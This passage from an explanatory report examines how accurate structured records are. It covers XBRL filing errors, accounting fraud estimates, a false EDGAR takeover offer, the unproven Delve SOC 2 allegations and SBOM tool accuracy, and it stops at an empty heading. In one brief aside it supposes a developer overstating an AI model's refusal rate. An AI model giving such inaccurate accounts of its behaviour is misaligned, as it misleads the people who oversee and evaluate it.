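*Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) reports the oldest published error rate, which is for arithmetic. The study covered the first round of mandatory filings, from about 400 large companies. In a quarter of the filings, at least one reported figure differed from the sum of its components. The main cause was confusion about positive and negative signs.

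Sign errors are easy to make because printed accounts and XBRL have different conventions for deductions. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, costs of 60 and a profit of 40. The printed accounts may show the costs in brackets, as a deduction. In XBRL the costs are normally a positive 60, and the taxonomy specifies that software should subtract them. If the company enters −60, software subtracts a negative number and calculates a profit of 160. A consistency rule can detect that this doesn't match the reported 40.

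That study covers companies' first attempts at XBRL filing, before Inline XBRL and the DQC rules existed, so its 25 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest. It also isn't comparable with the later figure of 34 percent, which counts many more kinds of error.

The article that gives the 34 percent figure is undated, but it appears to be from 2020. Its image dates from September 2020, and its description of the FASB as having started to adopt the DQC rules also fits that year. The figure is a share of "the most recent SEC filings", but the article doesn't specify which forms or which quarter. The figure counts each filing with an error once, regardless of how many errors the filing has or how serious they are. XBRL International, which maintains the XBRL standard, points out that a filing can contain thousands of tagged items, so one error may affect a very small part of it.

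Results for 2024 use a different measure, the number of errors. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024) reports that five rules together flagged 10,583 errors in the first half of that year.

| Rule | Errors, January to June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Custom tags for basic and diluted earnings per share | 3,257 |
| Inappropriate presentation of cash flow items | 2,542 |
| Incorrect relationships between tags in a calculation | 2,213 |
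| Incorrect tags for a change in accounting standards | 1,295 |
| Totals that don't add up in the financial statements | 1,276 |

These five rules accounted for just over 35 percent of all errors, which implies a total of roughly 30,000 errors. The same five led the list for 2024 as a whole. According to the meeting notes, errors have continued to fall over time, but the notes don't include the share of filings with at least one error, so they can't be used to update the 34 percent figure.

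XBRL US publishes live graphs for 2025 and 2026 of the number of errors each rule finds in filings EDGAR has accepted. These, too, show quarterly totals rather than error rates. XBRL US cautions against reading a trend into the latest quarter, and counts normally rise during the annual reporting season, when companies file longer documents.

A raw count can also be misleading because the errors aren't independent. Most of the errors under the cash flow rule came from clients of one service provider. A single firm's habit or software setting can add many errors to the national total, and correcting it can quickly lower that total.

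For each rule, the committee plans to count the filings that are checked and pass as well as those that fail, which would give it a better denominator for failure rates. Fifty failures would be a rate of 25% for a rule that applies to 200 filings, but 1% for one that applies to 5,000.

### Why the counts depend on the rules

The best-known evidence that the rules work comes from their first months. The first set took effect on January 1, 2016, and covered incorrect negative values, impossible relationships between values, and wrong dates. In the first quarter of 2016, companies made 64 percent fewer of these errors than a year earlier, according to XBRL US's *Success Builds Momentum to Enact Additional Rules and Improve Element Selection Process* (2016). These errors fell 70 percent at the largest companies and 60 percent at smaller ones. The rules enabled checks on more than 1.9 million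 data points in the first quarter of 2016.

Such a large fall in errors so soon after the rules appeared is hard to explain without them, although the comparison has no control group and XBRL US, which wrote the rules, had an interest in their success. Later results fit the same pattern. Errors have declined for the rules that EDGAR uses to generate warnings. Foreign companies that use international accounting standards have a higher error rate, and EDGAR doesn't run DQC rules written for those standards. Foreign companies may differ in other ways too, but even a warning seems to prompt many companies to correct their data.

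The 64 percent fall applies only to errors that the first rules could detect. Suppose a group of filings had contained 300 such errors and 500 of other kinds. The official count would fall by 64 percent, from 300 to 108, but if the other 500 errors remained, the total would fall by only 24 percent, from 800 to 608. This calculation can't be done for actual filings because the number of other errors is unknown.

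The count can also rise without filings getting worse. In early 2017 the committee added items to its list of values that shouldn't be negative, and the number of negative-value errors went up. XBRL US attributes the apparent increase to the new rules. Similarly, a small company that tagged its public float as $78 in 2024 would not have broken the scaling rule, because the committee hadn't written it yet.

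DQC rules covered only 10 of the 14 data quality issues that the SEC had published reminders about by September 2024. The committee has since continued to add rules. XBRL International's *FASB proposes updates to 2026 Data Quality Rules taxonomy* (2025) reports more than 25 new or revised rules in the proposal for 2026, and XBRL US's *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance* lists another eight checks open for comment from December 1, 2026.

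XBRL US has remarked that if every public company used the rules, the error count would in theory drop to zero. Every filing would then obey every rule, but one could still tag a $78 million float as $62.4 million.

### Do the flagged errors matter to investors?

If investors rely on the tagged data, errors in it should have some effect on markets. Foshag (2025), in the University of Tennessee doctoral dissertation *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, tested this for errors that the DQC rules flag in annual reports. Foshag looked for greater information asymmetry, meaning a wider gap between what some investors know and what others know, and for less efficient stock prices, meaning prices that absorb new information less well.

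Foshag found no evidence of either effect. This may be partly because investors ignore the tagged data, but further analysis suggested that the main reason was that flagged errors were only weakly linked to any material loss of precision in the accounting information investors use to value a company.

The 2024 results make this plausible. The most common error was using a custom tag for earnings per share where the committee expects a standard one. Software that compares thousands of companies may then miss the figure, but the number itself can be correct, and an investor who follows that company can read it in the report. Only one of the five leading rules tests whether totals add up, and it produced the fewest errors of the five.

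Foshag concludes that investors shouldn't expect significant market benefits from a regulatory effort to eliminate DQC errors. That is reasonable for the average flagged error, but an average over many minor errors can hide a few serious ones. For example, a float of $78 million tagged as $78 could cause a program that sorts companies by size to misclassify the company.

The study also can't show whether unflagged errors matter. It compares filings that have DQC errors with filings that don't, but the second group may contain mistakes that no rule covers. If a wrong but plausible figure does more harm than an unusual tag, some of the most harmful filings could be in the second group, which would make the two groups look more alike.

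Tagging errors may matter more as more investors read filings by machine. SEC staff told Congress in June 2026 that investors increasingly use machine learning, and cited research in which language models made fewer errors with structured data than with ordinary web pages. A person surprised by a public float of $78 can check the sentence in the report, but a program that downloads only the tagged values doesn't have that sentence.

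## How do deliberately false records pass?

Format and consistency rules are much better at catching honest mistakes than fraud. An honest mistake often breaks a rule, for example by producing a total that doesn't add up or a value outside its range, but someone fabricating a record can read the rules first and choose figures that satisfy all of them.

### Figures that add up

Suppose a company sells goods for 100, pays costs of 60 and makes a profit of 40. All its customers pay in cash, and there is no tax. Its managers want to report a profit of 60. The table shows three ways to do it and applies two ordinary accounting rules to each.

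| Entry | True accounts | Change profit only | Also change revenue | Also invent unpaid bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Costs | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Profit | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rise in unpaid customer bills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cash from operations | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Profit = revenue − costs | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Cash = profit − rise in unpaid bills | passes | fails | fails | passes |

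In the last column, the invented 20 is money that customers supposedly owe. The balance sheet still balances because customers' unpaid bills and shareholders' equity both rise by 20. The managers leave the cash figure alone because someone could check it against a bank statement.

Adding rules would not stop every deliberately false record from passing. The five entries obey two equations, so the managers can choose three of them freely and calculate the other two. In general, *m* independent equations of this kind leave *n* − *m* of a record's *n* numbers free. More equations would reduce that number, but not to zero. Rules that fixed every entry would determine a company's revenue without using any information about the company.

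A fabricator can also read the validation rules in advance. The SEC and XBRL US publish theirs, and a dishonest company can submit test filings to EDGAR and revise its figures until they pass.

How well a rule catches accidental errors doesn't show how well it will catch fraud. A rule that catches 90 percent of the accidental errors in a sample will catch none of the fabrications if every fabricator runs it before filing and adjusts the figures until they pass.

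Consistency rules make lying harder because each invented number needs others to support it, and those may look odd. In the example, unpaid bills jump from nothing to a sixth of revenue, and an analyst might ask why. The managers can respond by telling a smaller lie, so this kind of scrutiny probably limits the size of a fraud more than it prevents one. A developer who wants to overstate the refusal rate of Heron-2 has fewer numbers to make consistent than the managers do, only one rate and one count.

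### A false takeover offer on EDGAR

On May 14, 2015, the share price of the cosmetics company Avon rose 20 percent after a filing on EDGAR announced a tender offer, a public bid to buy a company's shares from its investors. The offer was false, and SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria. SEC (2020) described the supposed bidder, PTG Capital Partners, as one of two "fictitious entities used to perpetrate the fraud".

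The XBRL checks did not apply here because a takeover offer is a text document, not a set of tagged accounts. EDGAR's identity check doesn't help either, because an invented firm with an account will match its own entry in the SEC's records. The process also did not require the buyer to have any money.

The SEC alleged that a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev, controlled an account with a large position in Avon that had been losing value. He held it through contracts for difference, which pay the holder when a share price rises without the holder owning the share. Nedev allegedly sold almost half of them at the inflated price, for an extra profit of only about $5,000. According to the complaint, EDGAR had also published a false takeover offer for the Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in 2012, three years before the one for Avon. The complaint also described a false press release from 2014 about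 the insurer Tower Group.

The evidence against the defendants came from outside the filings. Investigators compared trading around the separate events and found accounts that had held losing positions in each company before its price jumped. Three weeks after the Avon filing, a court froze two accounts holding about $2 million.

The case ended in March 2020. Two companies that owned the accounts agreed to pay about $31,270 in profits and interest, plus $1 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the allegations. The court ordered Nedev to pay $470,000 in a default judgment, so the allegations against him never went to trial.

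The SEC holds filers responsible for the truth of what they file. Its Rule 10b-5, one of the provisions it invoked in the Avon case, makes it unlawful "to make any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. EDGAR's acceptance of a document doesn't mean anyone at the SEC has verified it. The SEC relies instead on punishing false filings afterward, which works only if it can find the filer. It had to drop PTG Capital Partners from the Avon case because no such firm existed.

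EDGAR's newer login rules, EDGAR Next, address this weakness. Since September 2025, filers have had to log in through individual accounts with multi-factor authentication, and companies have had to authorise the people who file for them. Before that, those people shared the company's access codes. The new rules make it harder to file with stolen codes and easier to trace a filing to a person. They don't check the filing's contents, so someone with a genuine account can still announce an offer they have no money to pay for, and an authorised employee can still file the accounts in the last column of the table above.

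### How common is accounting fraud?

An invented takeover offer is likely to be discovered quickly, because no buyer pays. False accounts can go undetected for years, which makes accounting fraud hard to count. Researchers can count the discovered cases, but to estimate the total they also need to know what share of frauds is discovered.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that share from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron. About one-fifth of large US public companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for problems. Journalists, investors and short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also suspicious of Andersen's former clients. The researchers counted only misconduct that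 began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny couldn't have deterred it.

The calculation starts from a simple identity:

share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught / share of frauds caught

The first quantity on the right is observable. To estimate the second, the researchers compared how often fraud was discovered at former Andersen clients and at other companies. Suppose both groups had the same rate of fraud, but it was discovered at 3 percent of the former clients and 1 percent of the others. If the extra scrutiny of former clients exposed every fraud, the true rate was 3 percent and normal scrutiny detects one in three. If it exposed only 80 percent, the true rate was 3.75 percent and normal scrutiny detects about 27 percent. The normal detection rate can therefore be no higher than the lower observed rate divided by the higher one, so the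 resulting estimate of fraud is a minimum.

An estimated 33 percent of frauds come to light in normal times (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 45 percent). On that basis, about 10 percent of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (interval, 7 to 14 percent), while 41 percent misreported their accounts in ways that were not simple clerical errors.

These numbers depend on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues defend it by pointing out that Andersen was convicted of obstruction of justice, not bad auditing, and that a higher court unanimously overturned the conviction. They also cite two earlier studies in which Andersen's clients had accounting records about as good as those of similar companies. If the clients were worse, part of the gap between the groups would reflect more fraud rather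 than more detection, and the method would overstate how much fraud stays hidden.

Suspicion could also have produced more accusations without uncovering more fraud. An auditor who has just taken over a client from Andersen might object to accounts that another auditor would let pass. For one of their measures, the researchers reduced this risk by leaving out lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. But none of the cases reached a verdict, so no court decided whether the companies had intended to deceive. The researchers call all the fraud they count "alleged fraud".

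A 2014 draft of the same study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, gave different estimates, putting the detection rate at one-quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. *Fraud Power Laws* cites Zakolyukina (2018), who used a statistical model of how managers manipulate earnings, for an estimate that between 10 and 22 percent of firms misreport each year. These figures are all large enough to matter but too far apart to support a precise rate.

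### Why the fraud figures differ

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. Dyck and colleagues applied their method to four measures and got a different detection rate for each.

| Measure | What it counts | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | Shareholder lawsuits over misstatements that an auditor revealed, directly or indirectly | 29% |
| Restatements | Corrections of published accounts, apart from clerical errors | 34% |
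| All securities fraud lawsuits | Material misstatements and omissions, including some with no accounting violation | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | Cases in which the SEC took action and published a release | 52% |

The SEC's enforcement cases are the most likely to involve serious misconduct, but they are few because the agency lacks the resources to pursue every case. From 2001 to 2014 it issued an average of 54 enforcement releases a year, compared with 220 shareholder lawsuits. The lawsuits cover a wider range of issues, including some outside accounting. For instance, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from illegal price-fixing, although its accounts recorded that revenue correctly.

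A restatement shows that published accounts were wrong, but not that anyone lied. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, found that 3 percent of restatements cited fraud. That is a share of restatements, not of companies, so it doesn't measure how common fraud is. It excludes fraud that nobody discovers, and it can miss deliberate misstatements that companies correct but describe as errors.

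The share of restatements that cite fraud can be much lower than the share of companies committing it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 commit fraud, and investigators expose 33 of them. In the same year, 130 companies restate their accounts, mostly because of honest errors, and four of those restatements cite fraud. Fraud then appears in about 3 percent of restatements, although 10 percent of companies are committing it.

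None of these figures is a fraud rate for XBRL filings. The data that Dyck and colleagues used end in 2005, four years before the SEC adopted its XBRL rules, and the other estimates don't separate tagged filings from untagged ones. Still, auditors with access to the offices, staff and bank records of the companies in the study had examined their accounts every year, and Dyck and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the frauds went undetected. An automatic check has much less information to work with because it reads only the finished accounts.

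### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a software start-up, of helping to produce false records by the hundred. Delve sells software that it says uses AI to prepare companies for security audits. It was founded by two MIT dropouts, and investors had valued it at about $300 million. Delve denies the accusations, which remain unproven.

Most of them concern SOC 2 reports, which software companies show to customers as evidence that they handle data securely. The company describes its systems and lists its security controls, such as staff training or virus scanning. An independent licensed accountant then designs and runs tests of those controls and writes the conclusions. A "Type II" report covers how well the controls worked over a period of months.

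According to *Delve*, a Substack post (DeepDelver, 2026), the company put the auditor's conclusions into reports before any auditor had seen the evidence. The writer claims to work for a former client and to have investigated with people at other client companies. Their main evidence is a spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports, which became publicly accessible in late 2025.

The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. DeepDelver searched the reports for particular sentences and found one about an "Endpoint Security Solution" in 493 of them and an ungrammatical one about security policies in 492. This shows only that the reports shared certain sentences, but some later accounts claimed that 493 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver also alleges that nearly everything else in the reports came from one template.

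Shared descriptions are weak evidence of fraud, since many companies use the same security measures. The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports gave the same reasons for being unable to test the same four controls. For example, every report stated that the company had experienced no security incidents and left out the same word in that sentence. All 259 also stated that no customer had ended its contract during the period, so there had been no chance to test whether the company deleted a departing customer's data.

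Suppose each company had a 99 percent chance of losing no customers during the period, which DeepDelver says lasted three months. If the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7 percent. With a 95 percent chance for each company, it would be about two in a million. It is much more likely that somebody copied the sentence without checking whether it was true of each company.

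Some other drafts give more direct evidence about the order of events, because they already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's overall verdict before the client had supplied a signature, a description of its business or a diagram of its network. DeepDelver also reports that Delve marked training, background checks and device security as complete for employees of the writer's own company who had done none of them. This claim rests mainly on the word of an anonymous accuser, but if true, the practice would be worse than reusing text, because the underlying evidence would be false as well.

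A completeness check would have found little wrong with these documents, because they had the sections a SOC 2 report should have. A customer who received a single report could not have noticed the repetition, which became visible only when someone compared hundreds of reports that were supposed to be confidential. A fabricator who expected such a comparison could now easily vary the wording with a language model.

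### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the central accusation. It says that Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the client to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve also says that the templates come from the auditors, that overlap between reports is normal in the industry, and that its pre-filled board minutes and policies are starting points for clients to revise.

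This explains the shared descriptions of security measures well enough. It explains the test results less convincingly, because whether a customer left is a fact about a particular company, not a standard phrase. But the leaked reports were drafts, and a placeholder in a draft does no harm if an auditor later does the test and replaces it. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors instead signed the reports without meaningful testing. The drafts alone can't settle this, but comparing the auditors' working papers with the signed reports and the clients' actual systems could.

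In April 2026 Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits to all active customers, removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik did not concede fraud. He called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal its data. Even if the files were stolen, their contents could be genuine. The new measures don't establish whether there was fraud either, since a company might take them to fix a real problem or to reassure nervous customers.

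The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reported that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients announced they were moving to competitors. Y Combinator and these clients had lost confidence in Delve, but their business decisions did not establish that it had committed fraud.

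In late May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) acknowledged that the allegations were still unproven. Chio runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2. He argues that customers should ask whether a supplier does what its report claims, not just whether it has one. He notes that even a genuine Type II report covers only selected controls over a limited period.

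Accountants had begun to worry about hurried SOC 2 work before the accusations became public. In February 2026, *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, warned that people could question auditors' independence if they agreed to unrealistic deadlines or if the platform that referred the client promised favourable results. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, has since told peer reviewers, who inspect the work of other audit firms, to look for risks in SOC 2 engagements. It planned to expand its oversight of those reviews from June 1, 2026, according to the compliance firm CertPro.

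## How accurate are software bills of materials?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is easier to verify than a financial report, because anyone with a program's source files can often install it and see which components are installed, while an outsider can't easily recount a company's sales. Researchers have generated tens of thousands of SBOMs and compared samples of them with the software they describe. Many of these SBOMs conform to their standard but omit components or give the wrong versions and licences, and these errors come from ordinary tools rather than fraud. The studies cover conventional software, although the same standards can now describe AI models.

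### How a tool builds an SBOM

Most programs depend on packages, pieces of code that other people publish for reuse. Those packages often depend on further packages, called indirect or transitive dependencies. A program called a package manager downloads them all.

A developer writes a manifest, which lists the packages that the project uses directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. The package manager can then generate a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including those that the project uses only because other packages depend on them. Most SBOM tools read these files and don't examine the program's own code.

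Suppose the manifest of an invented project has one line:

```
chartkit >=2.0,<3.0
```

When someone installs the project, the package manager chooses chartkit 2.4, the newest version in the range. It also downloads fontkit 1.1, which chartkit needs. An accurate SBOM would list both packages with these version numbers, but the manifest contains neither number and doesn't list fontkit.

In 2024, Yu, Song and colleagues, in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, examined how four popular tools deal with such a line.

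| Tool | Treatment of a version range | Resulting entry |
|---|---|---|
| Syft and Trivy | Drop the package without a warning | None |
| GitHub's dependency graph | Copy the range | chartkit >=2.0,<3.0 |
| Microsoft's SBOM tool | Look up the newest version in the range | chartkit 2.4 |

Only Microsoft's tool looked for indirect dependencies such as fontkit, and it often missed them. The version numbers it lists also depend on when the SBOM is generated. If chartkit 2.5 comes out next week, an SBOM generated after that will list 2.5, even if the customer's copy of the program still contains 2.4.

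These problems affect a large share of real projects. Yu and colleagues collected 7,876 projects, and 93 percent of the Python ones had no lock file. Only 46 percent of the packages in Python's most common type of manifest had an exact version, and about 74 percent of Python dependencies were indirect. The researchers also compared the tools' output with the packages that Python's package manager would install. Microsoft's tool listed 73 percent of those packages with the right name and version, but the other three tools listed 10 percent or less. An attacker can also exploit the differences between tools to hide a component.

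Lock files make it much easier to produce an accurate software bill of materials. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) tested Syft and Trivy on lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. Both tools produced identical and 100 percent accurate lists of packages and versions for every project, but the paper measured accuracy against the same lock files. The test therefore shows that both tools can copy a lock file without mistakes, but the program a customer receives may still differ from that file. The test didn't cover licences or suppliers because lock files don't list them.

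Many projects would first need a lock file. Zhou and colleagues tried to generate the missing ones automatically and succeeded for 96.4 percent of Rust projects but only 19.1 percent of Python projects. They used only one package manager for Python, and others would probably have handled more projects.

### The US minimum elements

A US executive order of May 2021 brought SBOMs into federal software purchasing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) then set out minimum elements for them, including seven data fields. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) looked for these fields in 10,000 SBOMs that the code-hosting site GitHub had generated for 1,000 popular projects in each of ten programming languages.

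| NTIA field | Content | GitHub SBOMs with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who creates and identifies the component | 0% |
| Component name | The supplier's name for the component | 100% |
| Version | Which release of the component it is | 29.9% (Python) to 98.8% (Swift) |
| Other unique identifiers | A key for looking the component up in databases | 100% |
| Dependency relationship | Which component includes which | 100% |
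| Author of the SBOM data | Who or what created the SBOM entry | 100% |
| Timestamp | When the author assembled the data | 100% |

The version row includes an SBOM only if it gives a version for every direct dependency. None of the 10,000 files met every requirement on the list, because none named a supplier.

A check for these fields measures completeness, and a tool can satisfy it without supplying any information. An SBOM in the SPDX format may list a component's licence as NOASSERTION, meaning the author makes no claim about it. Software that only tests whether the field is empty will accept this entry, just as EDGAR accepts 9999 as the number of an auditor who doesn't exist. Bhuiyan and colleagues therefore didn't count NOASSERTION, NONE or UNKNOWN as licence data. For versions, they excluded only blanks and UNKNOWN, so a range such as ">=2.0,<3.0" would count even though it doesn't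 identify a specific version.

Omitting components can also improve a completeness score. In GitHub's SBOMs, 100 percent of the indirect dependencies had a version. The researchers found that when a direct dependency has no version, GitHub's tool leaves out everything beneath it. If the invented manifest listed "chartkit" without a version range, fontkit would disappear from the SBOM. Every indirect dependency still on the list would have a version, so the score would stay at 100 percent.

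### Conformance without agreement

Wang and colleagues tested SBOMs for conformance, agreement between tools and accuracy. They ran six tools on 3,287 popular projects, mostly in C or C++, Java and Python, first in October 2024 and again with updated tools in October 2025. This produced 55,444 SBOMs in total.

In the first round, every tool scored 100 percent on the mandatory fields of its standard, in every language. This score is very easy to achieve because those fields describe the SBOM file, not the software. CycloneDX, the other main standard, has only two mandatory fields, the name of the format and the version of the standard, and a tool can fill in both without opening the project.

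Wang and colleagues inspected the SBOMs that one tool, ScanCode, produced for 100 Python projects and found none of the packages that the projects depended on. Half of the files listed only the project itself as a component, and the other half listed only ScanCode. The researchers call perfect scores on mandatory fields a "dangerous illusion of completeness".

The tools did much worse on the fields that government policy asks for. GitHub's tool and ORT never filled in the supplier. Microsoft's tool filled it in for 62 percent of components in Python projects, but in a smaller accuracy test the supplier was correct only about 10 percent of the time.

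The researchers measured agreement between two tools by dividing the number of matching components by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 100 components, another lists 40, and 30 of them match, the agreement is 30 percent. Average agreement across all pairs of tools was 7.84 percent for C and C++, 10.09 percent for Python and 12.77 percent for Java. The pair with the highest agreement for Java, Syft and cdxgen, reached 63.9 percent.

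Part of the disagreement comes from a strict definition of a match, which required two entries to have the same name and sufficiently similar versions and identifiers. For C and C++ projects, ORT and Microsoft's tool agreed on 76 percent of components by name alone but on less than 3 percent under the full definition, largely because ORT rarely supplied the identifier. For most other pairs of tools, agreement changed far less, so their lists did contain different components.

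A year of software updates brought no statistically significant improvement in agreement between tools, which averaged between 6.77 and 8.70 percent in October 2025, depending on the language. On average, the new version of a tool agreed with the old version on only about half of the components. A company that updates its SBOM tool could therefore see its inventory change considerably even though its software has stayed the same.

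To test accuracy, the researchers drew up correct component lists for 100 small Python projects. Two of them independently read the dependency files and the code's import statements, and looked up licences and suppliers in official sources. They then calculated each tool's precision (the share of components it listed that are in the project) and recall (the share of components in the project that it listed).

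GitHub's tool did best, with a precision of 73.8 percent and a recall of 58.5 percent, but it produced usable SBOMs for only 36 of the projects. The runner-up, cdxgen, had a precision of 29.8 percent and a recall of 43.0 percent. No tool got more than 18.5 percent of licences right. Licences are hard to identify because a tool usually has to look them up online, and the source may be incomplete. For example, the official Python registry may return no licence for the package elasticsearch, although the project's web page states one.

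### Accuracy by language and field

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested accuracy on 600 of their projects, 200 each in Python, Java and JavaScript. For Python, they installed each project's dependencies and recorded the resulting packages. For Java, they used a package manager to work out the full set of dependencies, and for JavaScript they read the lock file. They took the correct licences from public registries.

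They combined precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a program has 16 components and an SBOM lists 10, of which 8 are correct. Precision is 80 percent, recall is 50 percent and F1 is about 62 percent. A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall, so a tool can't score well by listing every possible component or only the one it is sure of.

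| Language and tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Versions right | Licences right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 29.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Python, Microsoft | 44.4% | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% | 27.6% |
| Java, GitHub | 46.8% | 38.2% | 35.9% | 53.7% | 28.5% |
| Java, Microsoft | 79.3% | 98.4% | 84.6% | 95.6% | 8.7% |
| JavaScript, GitHub | 88.2% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
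| JavaScript, Microsoft | 87.9% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 88.8% | 78.5% |

The last two columns cover only components that the tool correctly identified. Each F1 in the table is an average over projects, so it can't be calculated from the average precision and recall beside it. If one project has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 10 percent, and another has the reverse, both averages are 55 percent, but each project's F1 is 18 percent.

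GitHub's SBOMs failed the NTIA list in all three languages because they omitted suppliers, but their F1 ranged from 29.0 percent for Python to 85.3 percent for JavaScript. A buyer who rejected every SBOM that failed the list would discard the good JavaScript inventories along with the poor Python ones. If GitHub added a supplier to every entry, about 96 percent of its JavaScript SBOMs and 30 percent of its Python SBOMs would meet the list, but the component data would be no more accurate.

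A buyer can learn somewhat more from the version field. GitHub's tool was most accurate in JavaScript, where its version data was also most complete, probably because lock files help with both. But a filled version field can still be wrong. In Python projects, GitHub's tool gave a version for about 80 percent of components on average, but in the accuracy test only 21.6 percent of its versions were right. Microsoft's tool gave a version for nearly every component in all three languages, and its accuracy ranged from 69.8 to 95.6 percent.

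The JavaScript results probably overstate the tools' accuracy. The researchers sampled only JavaScript projects with lock files and used those files as the correct answer. GitHub's tool also reads lock files, so the test was partly circular, like the one by Zhou and colleagues. In the older collection by Yu and colleagues, 47 percent of JavaScript projects had no lock file.

Accuracy also varies between fields of the same SBOM. For Java, Microsoft's tool found nearly every component and got 95.6 percent of versions right, so its SBOMs would be a good basis for finding outdated packages. They would be of little use for checking licences, because only 8.7 percent of the licences were right. Trivy got 60.2 percent of Java licences right but found only 54.9 percent of the components.

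A score of 8.7 percent means that the other 91.3 percent of licences were either false or blank. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's tool gave a licence for only about 5 percent of components in Java projects, so most of its failures here were probably blanks. A blank is less harmful than a false licence because a reader can see that the information is missing.

Some SBOM entries lack a version because the developer listed the package in the manifest without one. Bhuiyan and colleagues traced 9,575 Python entries that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs and found that this was the reason for 62 percent of them. These entries accurately reproduced the manifest, but a reader still couldn't tell which version the software used.

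### What belongs in a correct inventory?

These accuracy figures depend on the ground truth, the independently established list that researchers treat as correct. The two recent studies drew up their lists differently, and the scores for Microsoft's tool on Python projects differed greatly between them.

| | Wang and colleagues | Bhuiyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Python projects | 100 | 200 |
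| Correct list of components | Packages in the project's files or imported by its code | Every package that the package manager installs |
| Correct entry if the developer gave no version | A blank | The installed version |
| Precision | 14.5% | 44.4% |
| Recall | 24.4% | 66.4% |
| Versions right | 11.1% | 69.8% |

The samples and tool versions also differed, so the scoring rules explain only part of the gap. In the first study, 74.4 percent of packages had no declared version, and Microsoft's tool normally supplies one anyway. Wang and colleagues counted this as an error because they couldn't verify the number and didn't want to reward guessing. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted it as correct if it matched the installed version. Their rule is more useful for finding out what is running on a computer, while the stricter one tests whether the SBOM reflects what the developer specified.

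Researchers also disagree about which packages belong on the list. Many projects use development dependencies, such as testing programs, that rarely end up in the finished product. Yu and colleagues found that these made up 76 percent of the packages in JavaScript manifests. Trivy left them out, while Syft and GitHub's tool included them. Suppose a manifest has 100 packages, 76 of them for development. A tool that lists all 100 has a precision of 24 percent if the correct list excludes development dependencies, and a tool that omits them has a recall of 24 percent if the correct list includes them. Each tool would score perfectly under the other definition.

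*Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) compares several official definitions and concludes that they conflict when applied to practical cases.

| Is it a component? | Yes, according to | No, according to |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service that the program calls | The US executive order | Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI |
| A library that belongs to the operating system | The US executive order | The NTIA |
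| Code that the program loads while running | The BSI | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| A standard library that comes with the programming language | The US executive order | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act |

Reichmann and colleagues propose defining a component as any part from an external source that the developer ships as executable code or that runs with the program, because any such part could introduce a vulnerability. This definition excludes outside services but includes code that a developer copies from another project.

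They then wrote 45 small test programs in six languages, using components they had made themselves so that they knew exactly what each program contained. Five tools found most of the components that came through a package manager. None found copied code in the basic copying test, and none detected a standard system library called from another language. A ground truth taken from a package manager also omits copied code, so an SBOM could score 100 percent against it and still lack vulnerable code that someone had pasted into the project.

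The tools also respond differently when they can't find the files they need. In some tests, ORT stopped with an error, while other tools produced an SBOM with no components. The source code of cdxgen includes a comment in favor of the second approach, "Some SBOM is better than no SBOM". But an empty SBOM can pass validation and suggest that the program has no outside components, while an error message at least alerts the user.

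### Missed vulnerabilities and false alarms

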